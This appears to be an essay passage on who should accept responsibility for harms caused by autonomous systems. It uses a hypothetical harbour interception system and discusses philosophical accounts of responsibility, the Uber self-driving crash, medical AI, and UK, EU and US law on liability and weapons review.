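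The precautionary principle gives only limited help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, treaties and European law define it as a principle for health and the environment. It supports acting against a danger that scientists reasonably suspect but cannot yet prove. At the harbour, similar reasoning could support either switching the system on to prevent attacks or leaving it off to prevent wrong stops.

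The officer can often reduce the uncertainty before exposing anyone to the risk. For a month, the system could watch the harbour with its disabling equipment disconnected and record which boats it would have stopped. If an attack seems likely in the meantime, a person could approve each interception.

The harbour also needs protection against failures that nobody has thought of. Engineers use several safety barriers for this, but they must be independent. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A single fire could destroy all three, so the chance that they all fail is higher than 1 in a billion. For the same reason, the rescue crew should not rely only on the system's radar to find a boat that the system has disabled.

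## Choosing who may fairly be asked to accept responsibility

Even if the fishing crews are safer with the system on, someone has to accept responsibility for what it does. The harbour's managers might ask a new officer on the night shift, who has a mortgage and a temporary contract. The officer would probably say yes, but it would be unfair to ask. A fair candidate is free to refuse, has adequate information and can alter or stop the deployment. The candidate should also share in its benefits.

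### What makes it fair to ask

Taddeo and Blanchard say that nobody can order a person to take a moral gambit, but pressure can work as well as an order. If a commander asks for volunteers in front of the whole unit, a soldier who stays silent may be passed over for promotion. People should therefore be able to refuse privately and without penalty. There also has to be another way to do the job. If a harbour would be defenceless without the system, an officer could hardly refuse freely, because they could be blamed for an attack. One good sign that officers are free to refuse would be that some have done so before and still have good careers.

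The officer needs the test results, along with the time and training to understand them. A manager who hands over a 400-page technical file an hour before the shift has not properly informed the officer. What someone needs to know depends on the decision they are making. An engineer who vouches for the software needs to know where customers will use it, while the officer needs to know how it handles small, dark boats.

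Power matters because accepting responsibility should make someone safer. An officer who can change the operating hours, demand more trials or call out a patrol boat can reduce the risk to the fishing crews. If the officer can only watch a screen, accepting responsibility doesn't reduce that risk and is useful mainly to people who want someone to blame. Even a stop button may not be enough. If the system wrongly disables a boat two seconds after spotting it, the officer can't press the button in time and can only prevent later mistakes.

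Candidates should share in the benefit, because people are likely to take too many risks when they collect the gains and others bear the losses. But a large reward can make it harder to refuse, for instance if the managers offer $50,000 to an officer who is behind on the rent. Some people may accept responsibility without a reward, as lifeboat volunteers accept danger, but a port authority that saves millions by using the system shouldn't rely on their generosity.

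Managers can make up for a missing benefit by paying more, but higher pay doesn't give an officer the power to stop the system. If a candidate lacks freedom, information or power, the managers should supply what is missing or ask someone else.

### Earlier control and expected benefit

*Closing the Responsibility Gap* (Gong, 2025) proposes a rule for cases in which no one seems to be responsible for a bad outcome. Responsibility should go primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily used some earlier control, which Gong calls "prerequisite control", in a way that made the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally when they did so.

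Suppose a shop owner buys a cleaning robot that learns as it works. The owner leaves it running overnight, and it floods the flat below. Nobody controlled the robot at that moment, but the owner had control at closing time, gave it up on purpose and expected to save on wages. Under Gong's rule the owner is responsible, even if the robot turns out to cost more than a cleaner, because the rule depends on what the owner expected to gain.

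The rule usefully directs attention to the time when someone still had a choice. Gong also argues that, in theory, at least one person meets both conditions in every responsibility gap, so the gap can always be closed.

Military commanders are a difficult case for this rule because the person with the most control may not be the person with the most to gain. Kiener argued in 2022 that a commander who uses autonomous weapons is not the person who benefits most from them, because she uses them to protect her soldiers and acts on behalf of her country. She may gain some prestige, but using the weapons probably doesn't change her salary. The manufacturer expects a profit, and a politician may expect to lose fewer votes over a war, but neither of them decides to launch the weapon.

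There may also be cases in which nobody expected a personal benefit, such as when a doctor at a charity sends an autonomous drone to carry medicine to a flooded village. Gong could count the satisfaction of helping as a benefit, but then almost everyone who chooses anything would meet the condition. The rule seems more useful for deciding who should accept responsibility first. If several people gave up control, it should usually be those who expected to gain most.

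### Honoré's system of bets

Tony Honoré, a legal philosopher, offered a more general defence of holding people responsible for outcomes they did not fully control. In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), he compared the practice to a system of bets. People get credit when their actions turn out well and discredit when they turn out badly, even if luck made the difference. A footballer who mishits a shot is still credited with the goal if it goes in. Honoré thought this was fair if the system applied to everyone impartially and each person had enough ability to come out ahead over time. Most adults do, because they succeed more often than they fail. It would be unfair to include someone who was bound to keep losing, such as a small child.

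The officer's bet is less attractive than the footballer's because the officer will get no credit if attackers stay away after hearing about the system. Nobody will know that it deterred them, but if it disables a fishing boat, everyone will hear about it.

The odds are also unclear. Suppose the officer receives an extra $5,000 a season for accepting responsibility, and would lose a career worth $500,000 if a wrong stop seriously injured anyone. At the pessimistic bound from the manufacturer's trials, the chance of at least one such injury in a season is about 14%, so the officer's average loss would be about $70,000. If the true rate of wrong stops is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 0.5% and the average loss is $2,500. The officer therefore can't tell whether the $5,000 is a good bargain or a terrible one.

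Suppose the officer somehow learns that the better odds are correct. Of 200 officers who accept on these terms, about one will still lose a career each season, while the other 199 will each be $5,000 better off. The officer who loses can't try again next week, as a footballer who misses can, and the others' gains are little comfort for a lost career.

The officers could pool their payments. At the better odds, 200 officers would together contribute $1 million a season and need to compensate for about one lost career, which the pool would easily cover. At the pessimistic bound, about 28 of them would lose their careers, which would cost about $14 million. If they all use the same system, a high error rate at one harbour probably means a high rate at the others, so adding more harbours does not make the pool safe.

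Honoré's argument therefore supports asking the officer to accept responsibility only if someone else limits what the officer could lose. The port authority could pay the officer's legal costs and promise that an officer who acted reasonably will keep the job. The officer would still have to face the skipper and explain the decision, but most people could bear doing that more than once.

### Companies, networks and states

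Organisations can survive losses that would ruin one person, but some philosophers doubt that an organisation can be morally responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that it can if it meets three conditions. It must face a choice between doing something good and doing something bad, it must have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and it must have enough control to choose between them. A port authority can meet all three when its board compares the system with patrol boats, reads the safety studies and votes.

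Taddeo and Blanchard's worry about blaming innocent members applies less to kinds of responsibility other than blame. A port authority can owe the skipper an apology and a new engine even if its payroll clerk did nothing wrong. A better reason for caution is that companies can close down or change their names. A company's acceptance is worth more if named people in it have the authority to keep its promises.

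Luciano Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016) defends holding everyone in a network who contributed to a harm fully responsible for it, regardless of fault. Taddeo and Blanchard criticised this approach for avoiding blame.

This could work well after an accident, when the engineers, trainers and managers could each look for something to change. It is less useful for choosing whom to ask beforehand, because it treats a junior tester the same as the director who halved the testing budget. An investigator may also struggle to reconstruct the network, especially if a government keeps part of it secret.

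People can share responsibility without each having less of it. If Kiener is right that each contributor can be answerable for the whole harm, the officer's acceptance doesn't reduce the director's responsibility.

The main candidates have different strengths, and none of them is likely to be the best on every count.

| Candidate | Freedom to refuse | Information | Power | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
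| Engineer | Fair, if other jobs are available | Good on the design, often poor on how customers use it | Over part of the design | Salary, perhaps shares |
| Manufacturer | Usually good, though refusing a large customer is expensive | Best on tests and known faults | Over design and updates | Profit |
| Commander or director | Usually good | Often only a summary | Over purchases, staffing and where the system operates | Prestige, and savings for the organisation |
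| Operator on duty | Often weak | Best on conditions that night | Over switching it off, and sometimes over hours and area | Wages |
| State | Good | Depends on what others report | Over permits and bans | Security for its citizens |

Even a company can lose business by refusing. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A large company can survive losing a customer more easily than an engineer can survive losing a job. However, the dispute was about which uses to permit, not about whether Anthropic would accept responsibility in advance for whatever its models did.

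### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to work out the level from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor lost water. The plant's managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters, one of which clogged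 and set off the accident. The operators made mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes much more likely.

Elish begins with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Rafaela Vasquez's job in the car was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined what both Vasquez and Uber did.

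Vasquez was clearly at fault. The NTSB found from video that in about the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times towards the place where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. When police later recreated the scene, an officer in the car could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

Uber had also made several bad decisions. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because the designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people. The software switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, and it discarded the record of her movements with each switch.

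When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms, and had relied on the operator to step in. But the car gave Vasquez no warning when the delay began, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no dedicated safety manager, and supervisors seldom checked the video of operators at work. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's video before the crash. Uber must have known that some operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its rule against this in the preceding year.

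The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both Vasquez and the car "symptoms of a deeper problem", which was Uber's ineffective safety culture.

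The criminal case was much narrower. Polk (2019), an Arizona county attorney, wrote to a fellow prosecutor that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving reasons, and recommended further work on what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). Vasquez lost her job. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence than the original homicide charge (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation and ordered her to pay restitution for any economic losses to victims (Superior Court of Arizona, *Sentencing Order*, 2023).

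Vasquez is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. A driver who had been watching the road might well have stopped in time, so she deserved the blame she received, but Uber deserved blame too. She could take the wheel, but only Uber controlled the braking delay and whether she was alone in the car. Uber also expected to benefit from running more cars. It seems to meet all of List and Pettit's conditions, since it faced a choice about safety, had evidence of the danger and could have put a second person back in the car.

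If Vasquez had signed a statement before the drive accepting responsibility for whatever the car did, Uber could have cited it when asked why there was no second operator in the car, but Herzberg would have been no safer.

### Sharing responsibility for medical AI

Hospitals face a similar temptation to leave all the responsibility with the person nearest the machine. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, imagine a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than the radiologist's classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. The system is too opaque for anyone to find out why it made the mistake.

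Lang and colleagues think the radiologist does not deserve blame for the part of this error that comes from the system's opacity, but they still want the people involved to take responsibility for it voluntarily. They call this "forced supererogation", a term from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. A supererogatory act is one that goes beyond duty, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Ordinarily, failing to do it is not wrong. In a forced case, doing it is especially praiseworthy, and failing to do it is wrong but not blameworthy.

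One argument is that refusing responsibility would be wrong because everyone involved chose to work with a machine they could not fully understand. The programmers knew the machine would be opaque when they built it, and the hospital knew when it bought it. The hospital could have avoided the problem only by relying on doctors who make more mistakes.

Since it would be unfair for one person to bear all the costs, they divide up the work:

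- The hospital and its staff explain the system's recommendations to patients as well as they can, and answer for past harm.
- The programmers and their company try to anticipate errors and prevent them from happening again.

This division is sensible because it gives people tasks that suit their positions. The radiologist can talk to the family but can't retrain the software. The idea that people are "forced" to volunteer is harder to accept. If refusing is wrong, the radiologist is not free in the ordinary sense to refuse, although others may not blame them for doing so.

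Lang and colleagues also suggest that a doctor can take responsibility by saying "it was my fault". If the doctor was not at fault, this is untrue, and saying it could invite a lawsuit. They reply that a more accurate system should reduce medical errors overall, so doctors might face fewer claims. That may be right, but it won't help the doctor whose patient sues. A doctor could instead say, "I relied on the system, I'll tell you why, and I'll make sure its makers hear about this." This would give the family most of what they need without the doctor falsely admitting fault.

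They leave open whether their proposal would work outside medicine. They think it may suit armies, which have clear structures, better than self-driving cars.

There is little evidence about how many people would agree to such arrangements. Champagne and Tonkens suggested asking serving officers whether they would sign a blank check, but there seems to be no published survey of officers or engineers on this question. A useful survey would need to vary the terms, because someone who would never risk prison for a machine's mistake might readily agree to explain the mistake to a victim.

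### Who should accept what at the harbour

The harbour director chose the system over more patrol boats and decides how many people work each night. The director should accept responsibility for those choices, and for having a rescue boat ready. If the director cuts the night watch from two officers to one, the remaining officer should get a new chance to refuse.

An experienced officer can fairly accept responsibility for whether the system is on that night, where it operates and for how long, but only if the officer can change those settings and a patrol crew is ready in case the officer refuses. The new officer on a temporary contract should not be asked to accept it. The officer on duty also should not be held responsible for how the manufacturer trained the software.

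The manufacturer should vouch for its test results, tell the harbour about every update and find out why the system mistook a fishing boat for an attacker. The manufacturer expects to profit from the sale, and nobody else can correct the software. A named engineer could lead this work, but only if they have the authority to delay an update.

The port authority should bear the financial risk, since it saves money by using the system and can survive a loss that would ruin an officer. If the government wants the harbour to stay open for the whole country's sake during a threat, it should share the cost and do its own check of the safety evidence.

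If the manufacturer refuses to vouch for an update, the director shouldn't ask the officer to sign a broader statement to cover it, because the officer knows even less about the update than the manufacturer does and can't fix it. The system should stay off until someone who understands the update is willing to accept responsibility for it.

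## Setting the terms in procedures and law

The manufacturer, the director and the officer may each be willing to accept their part, but a spoken agreement leaves many of the terms unclear. After an accident, the officer may remember agreeing to one weekend while the director remembers a whole winter. Written terms let other people check what each person accepted and what they knew. Some laws similarly set out for whole industries, before any harm occurs, who must pay for it, explain it or be punished.

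### Eight recommendations and how they become formalities

Taddeo and Blanchard give armies eight recommendations for supporting people who decide whether to take a moral gambit. Each can help a deployer but can also become a formality.

The first is to buy systems with interpretable models, which people can understand directly. Software that explains a black box afterwards may misdescribe how the model works, so the harbour gains very little if the manufacturer keeps the black box and adds coloured highlights to its pictures. An interpretable model might follow a fixed rule that a boat never counts as more dangerous because it slows down. Camera images probably need a neural network, but the harbour could ask for one that only estimates a boat's size and speed, with a short list of readable rules to decide whether to stop the boat.

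Next, makers and armies should assess what makes the system's choice of targets hard to predict, and then make it more predictable. The assessment should list specific conditions, such as spray on the cameras, because an officer can't act on a general rating like "predictability: high".

The third recommendation is that decision-makers understand both the technology and the place where they use it. A training certificate mainly shows attendance, so the harbour could instead show the officer recordings of twenty boats, including some that the system got wrong, and ask what the system will do with each.

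The fourth, traceability, means that decision-makers can see how engineers developed the system and how the institution bought it, and that they promptly receive new information. The US defence department introduced a similar rule for its software in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes and must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. At the harbour, such a record would help only if someone told the officer when it changed.

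The fifth is to justify each use by weighing its risks and benefits and asking whether it is necessary. Including the question "What is different tonight?" on the form makes it a little harder to copy last week's justification, which is tempting in a quiet week.

The sixth is to minimise the risk of deaths, for example with a remote off switch. Such measures can be documented but unavailable in practice, like a rescue boat that has no crew after midnight.

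Redress is the seventh. The institution needs a way to find mistakes, assess the harm they caused and put them right. Taddeo and Blanchard see this as the institution answering for its members' decisions, and it does not cancel any praise or blame those members deserve. Redress fails if the fishing crews have never heard of the process or must give up their right to an explanation before they receive any money.

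The last recommendation is to audit both the system and how the institution buys and uses it. Checking that every document exists is easy but doesn't show whether any of them is true, so an auditor would learn more from an unannounced visit on a Saturday night.

Some evidence suggests that such procedures weaken in practice. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said that their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of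 its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the results may improve.

An institution can also keep a strict rule and let someone waive it. The US Department of Homeland Security now allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement of its AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. The officer must document the reasons, and the exception must be consistent with law and government-wide policy (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Emergencies may justify some waivers, but a person who accepted responsibility because a safeguard existed should be told immediately if it is waived, and should be free to reconsider.

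A simple way to tell whether a procedure is a formality is to ask when it last delayed or stopped a system. If nobody can remember a case, either every system deserved approval or the procedure is missing problems.

### Terms for the harbour officer

Suppose the police warn of an attack this weekend and an experienced officer is willing to switch the system on. The terms could read as follows (the details are invented).

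1. **System.** The acceptance covers software version 4.2 with the harbour's present cameras and radar. It ends if anyone changes any of these.
2. **Place and period.** It covers the main channel from 6 p.m. on Friday to 6 a.m. on Monday.
3. **Evidence.** The officer has read the results of all 1,000 trials. The officer knows that only 40 of them used small, dark, fast boats and that none took place in fog, and has questioned the testers.
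4. **Stop conditions.** The officer will switch the system off in fog, if the rescue boat has no crew, or if the police withdraw their warning. After a wrong stop, a person must approve each interception until the manufacturer has found the cause.
5. **Withdrawal.** The officer may withdraw at any time without penalty. The system then stays off, and patrol boats take over, unless another officer accepts. Withdrawing does not undo responsibility for anything that has already happened.
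6. **Payment.** The port authority will pay for injuries, damage and lost earnings caused by a wrong stop, whether or not anyone was at fault. It will also pay the officer's legal costs.
7. **Explanation.** The officer will meet the crew within a week and explain why the system was on. The director will explain the staffing and the choice of system. The manufacturer will hand over its records and explain the error.
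8. **Limits.** The officer does not promise that the system will make no mistakes, and does not answer for test results that someone else concealed. Nobody accepts blame in advance, but an inquiry may still find that someone was at fault.

After a wrong stop, the fourth term requires a person to approve each interception rather than shutting the system down completely. Attackers could exploit a complete shutdown by sending a harmless dark boat first, waiting for the system to disable it, and following with the explosives. Human approval is slower, but it still leaves the harbour with some protection.

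The last term departs from Taddeo and Blanchard, whose deployer accepts blame as a judgment of character. If blame depends on fault, a signature can't create it, and stating otherwise in the document would mainly deter careful officers. The officer still takes on a good deal, including the unwelcome task of meeting an injured deckhand and explaining their own part in what happened.

The terms are also short enough to read in a few minutes. A forty-page version might protect the port authority's lawyers better, but the officer would be less likely to understand it.

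### Britain names a company and protects the user

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a car to have an "authorised self-driving entity" before it may drive itself. This entity has general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal in the places and conditions listed in the car's authorisation. It should have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do this. A public register records its name, so an injured cyclist would know whom to approach.

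The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light while driving itself, this person commits no offence. The immunity ends if the car has signalled the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. It also doesn't protect users who tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

The Act counts a car as driving itself only if nobody has to watch the road and be ready to step in. The immunity would therefore not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, who had been told to do both. This limit seems sensible because it removes criminal responsibility for the driving from people who have legally handed over control.

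One part of the Act resembles a moral gambit. The government may require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it provides, but the company needs that individual's consent. If the company then gives false information or withholds what it had to provide, the nominated person commits the offence too, unless they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or fourteen for an aggravated offence, which applies when the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

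The nominated person vouches for the honesty of the information, which they can verify, and the defence protects them if they were careful. This is much less than signing a blank check, which would mean accepting punishment for whatever the car may do.

Compensation is a separate matter. Insurers will pay civil claims from other road users under a 2018 law, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The government can also order a company to compensate road users if the company broke a requirement or its car broke a traffic rule. Inspectors will investigate accidents to find their causes but must not give an opinion on blame, though readers may be able to infer it from their findings.

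None of this applies to cars on the road yet, and no user has the immunity until the government authorises the first vehicle. It cannot do so until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The minister Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament in June that it would receive the statement in 2027. The law firm CMS, in another of its guides, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

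### Europe's strict liability and its main defence

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), mostly concerns compensation. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly includes software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If the harbour's system went on sale earlier, the old rules still apply.

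Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Liability is strict, so they do not have to prove carelessness, but a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. Parents are surely entitled to expect that a robot dog won't gallop into a child, so the maker of Matthias's dog would probably have to pay.

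The harbour system is a harder case. If it makes only one wrong stop in 50,000 encounters, a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect better. The injured deckhand would then get nothing under the directive, even though the system caused the injury.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence does not cover all the harms that moral gambits concern, because a defect can be discoverable even when the accident it causes is unforeseeable. Nobody could have known that the skipper would come in without lights that night, but a few dozen more trials could have revealed that the system mistakes small, dark boats for attackers. The manufacturer would therefore probably have to pay.

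Showing that its own engineers were unaware of the problem would not help the manufacturer. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice held that the 1985 version of the defence depended on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the producer itself knew. The new version also takes account of a manufacturer's continuing control over a product, including the ability to send updates. If researchers discover a flaw in 2028 and the manufacturer can still update the software, it probably can't avoid paying for an accident in 2029 by arguing that nobody knew about the flaw in 2026.

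The defence is most likely to succeed when no available test could have found the problem, as might happen when a neural network misreads an image after a tiny change to it. Courts will have to decide whether knowing about this general weakness makes a particular failure discoverable. If they decide it doesn't, the victim bears the loss unless someone else has promised to pay. The sixth of the officer's terms covers this case.

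Governments may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or exclude it for certain products. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) surveyed national laws and found that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. By their count, only three of the 27 member states had finished writing the directive into national law. Germany has since done so (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

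A contract also cannot limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, and the manufacturer owes just as much if someone else's act contributed to the harm. The officer's signed statement accepting responsibility in advance therefore wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owed the deckhand, although national law might let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the port authority.

The directive also helps victims get information. If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This helps only people who sue, and the test records they receive do not necessarily explain what happened.

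Some losses fall outside the directive. The deckhand could claim for an injury, but the skipper could not claim for damage to a boat he uses only for work. The directive also does not cover money lost without any injury or damage to property or data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses from its AI agent.

The EU planned a second directive on liability for AI but withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for such a law in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October that strict product liability should cover software and AI. It expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

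### The Pentagon's reviews and the UN talks

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review a new weapon for approval before formal development and again before forces receive it. They consider, for example, whether it can complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if not, whether it can stop or request instructions.

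The review exempts some operator-supervised autonomous weapons that target equipment to defend bases or ships against sudden attacks. If the harbour were a naval base, its system might be exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive requires named officials to examine the evidence while they can still reject the weapon, which is one of the main benefits of a moral gambit. But the officials approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it. Commanders and operators remain responsible for using it with appropriate care and within the laws of war. The directive does not provide for payments to victims, and the review does not give their families an explanation.

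The directive's definitions are now in dispute. Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the same month that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval does not make them law.

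The Pentagon has been trying to approve some weapons faster. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on systems that stop hostile drones. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days, and officials should give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

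The memo does not change the rules for using these systems, and delay can lead to deaths when drones are attacking. Requiring reasons for a refusal is also fair. But if approvals don't need equally careful reasons, an unsure official will find it easier to approve. The same would be true at the harbour if an officer could accept with a signature but had to write a page to decline.

International rules are less developed. In 2019, the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Governments later asked the group to draft elements of an agreement in time for a conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text. A new protocol to the treaty governing the talks would take effect six months after twenty states had consented to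 it, so it could not be in force in December 2026. The talks also concern lethal weapons, so a protocol might not cover the harbour system.

### Promises by companies

Companies sometimes accept responsibility before the law requires it. In October 2015, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo had planned to lend a hundred self-driving cars to families in Gothenburg, but the first families received cars that they had to supervise. In 2022 it announced a feature that would drive on motorways without supervision, and in 2025 it dropped the laser sensor meant to support it. Volvo put no unsupervised self-driving car on general sale in the decade after its promise, so the promise exposed it to very little liability.

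Digital Diagnostics, a US company formerly called IDx, said it would accept liability for errors made by software that doctors were using, and would carry malpractice insurance. The software looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist checking it. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a similar policy for developers of autonomous medical AI in general.

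In the trial behind the authorisation, the software missed about one in eight patients who had the disease at the level it was designed to detect. The company therefore knew roughly how often to expect this kind of mistake and could arrange insurance for it. Volvo, by contrast, was promising to cover cars that hardly existed. A promise of this kind is easier to rely on when it specifies a product, a use and a source of money, as the officer's terms do.

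### Why insurance covers only payment

The different arrangements assign quite different things.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who explains | Who may face blame or punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour terms | Port authority | Officer, director and manufacturer, to the crew | Anyone an inquiry finds at fault |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Insurers under the 2018 law; sometimes the company | Company to the government; inspectors report on causes | Company and nominated individual, over safety information |
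| EU directive | Usually the maker | Maker discloses evidence if a court orders it | Nobody under the directive; other laws may apply |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not covered | Officials review evidence before use | Commanders and operators, under other laws |
| Company promises | Company or its insurer | Usually not covered | Not covered |

Insurance works well for payment because the skipper doesn't care whose money repairs his boat. But it matters to him who explains why the boat was disabled. An investigator sent by the insurer can't give the officer's reasons for switching the system on, because the investigator didn't make that decision.

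Blame is even harder to transfer. If the officer switched the system on to impress a visiting minister, a payment from the insurer would not make that decision any better. Courts in many countries also refuse to let people insure against criminal fines, because a fine does little to punish an offender if someone else pays it.

An insurer may struggle to set a price because the true rate of wrong stops is uncertain. The harbour's expected compensation is $150,000 a season at the pessimistic bound, but it would be only $5,000 if the true rate were 1 in 10,000. A flaw in shared software could also produce claims from many harbours at once. The insurer may respond by charging more, capping what it pays or asking for more trials. A high quote is useful to the officer because it comes from someone who stands to lose money by underestimating the risk.

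Insurers also need records. For self-driving cars, one of their main concerns is access to data showing whether the person or the car was in control, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At the harbour, the same log would help an insurer settle a claim and the officer explain the accident.

The port authority should read its insurance policy before anyone signs the terms. Many policies exclude acts of war, and some exclude terrorism, which could matter for a system that exists to stop attacks. Many also forbid the policyholder to admit liability without the insurer's consent. If an officer has promised to visit the skipper within a week, a lawyer could then tell the officer to say nothing. The port authority should get the insurer to agree in writing that the officer may describe what happened and apologise.

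## Judging the decision once the outcome is known

Suppose Ruth and Ben are security officers at two similar harbours. The police give them the same warning about explosive boats. They read the same trial results, accept the same terms and use the same system all winter, reconsidering whether to use it whenever conditions change. At Ruth's harbour, the system makes no mistakes. At Ben's, it wrongly disables a fishing boat, which drifts onto rocks, and a deckhand loses a leg. Ben will face an inquiry, but nobody will look into Ruth's decision, although it was the same as his.

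Many people would feel that Ben has done something worse. If they are right, a person's moral standing can depend on how a risk happens to turn out. The philosopher Bernard Williams named this "moral luck" in 1976.

### Whether bad luck makes Ben more to blame

Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, starts from the idea that nobody deserves moral criticism for what they could not control, and shows how often people's judgments conflict with it. If a truck driver puts off having his brakes checked and nothing happens, he has only a little to blame himself for. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs into the road.

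Nagel suggests that in cases like this, people's judgments roughly follow the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the harm. By that formula, Ben deserves no blame if he was not at fault, however serious the harm. Nagel agrees that a faultless driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for.

Nagel thinks difficult choices under uncertainty are different, because a choice that would otherwise be judged good may be judged bad once its result is known. If the American Revolution had failed and brought harsher repression, its leaders would still have made a noble attempt, but he thinks they would also have had to blame themselves for what they had helped bring on their compatriots. He denies that a person can always avoid reproach by choosing well on the evidence available.

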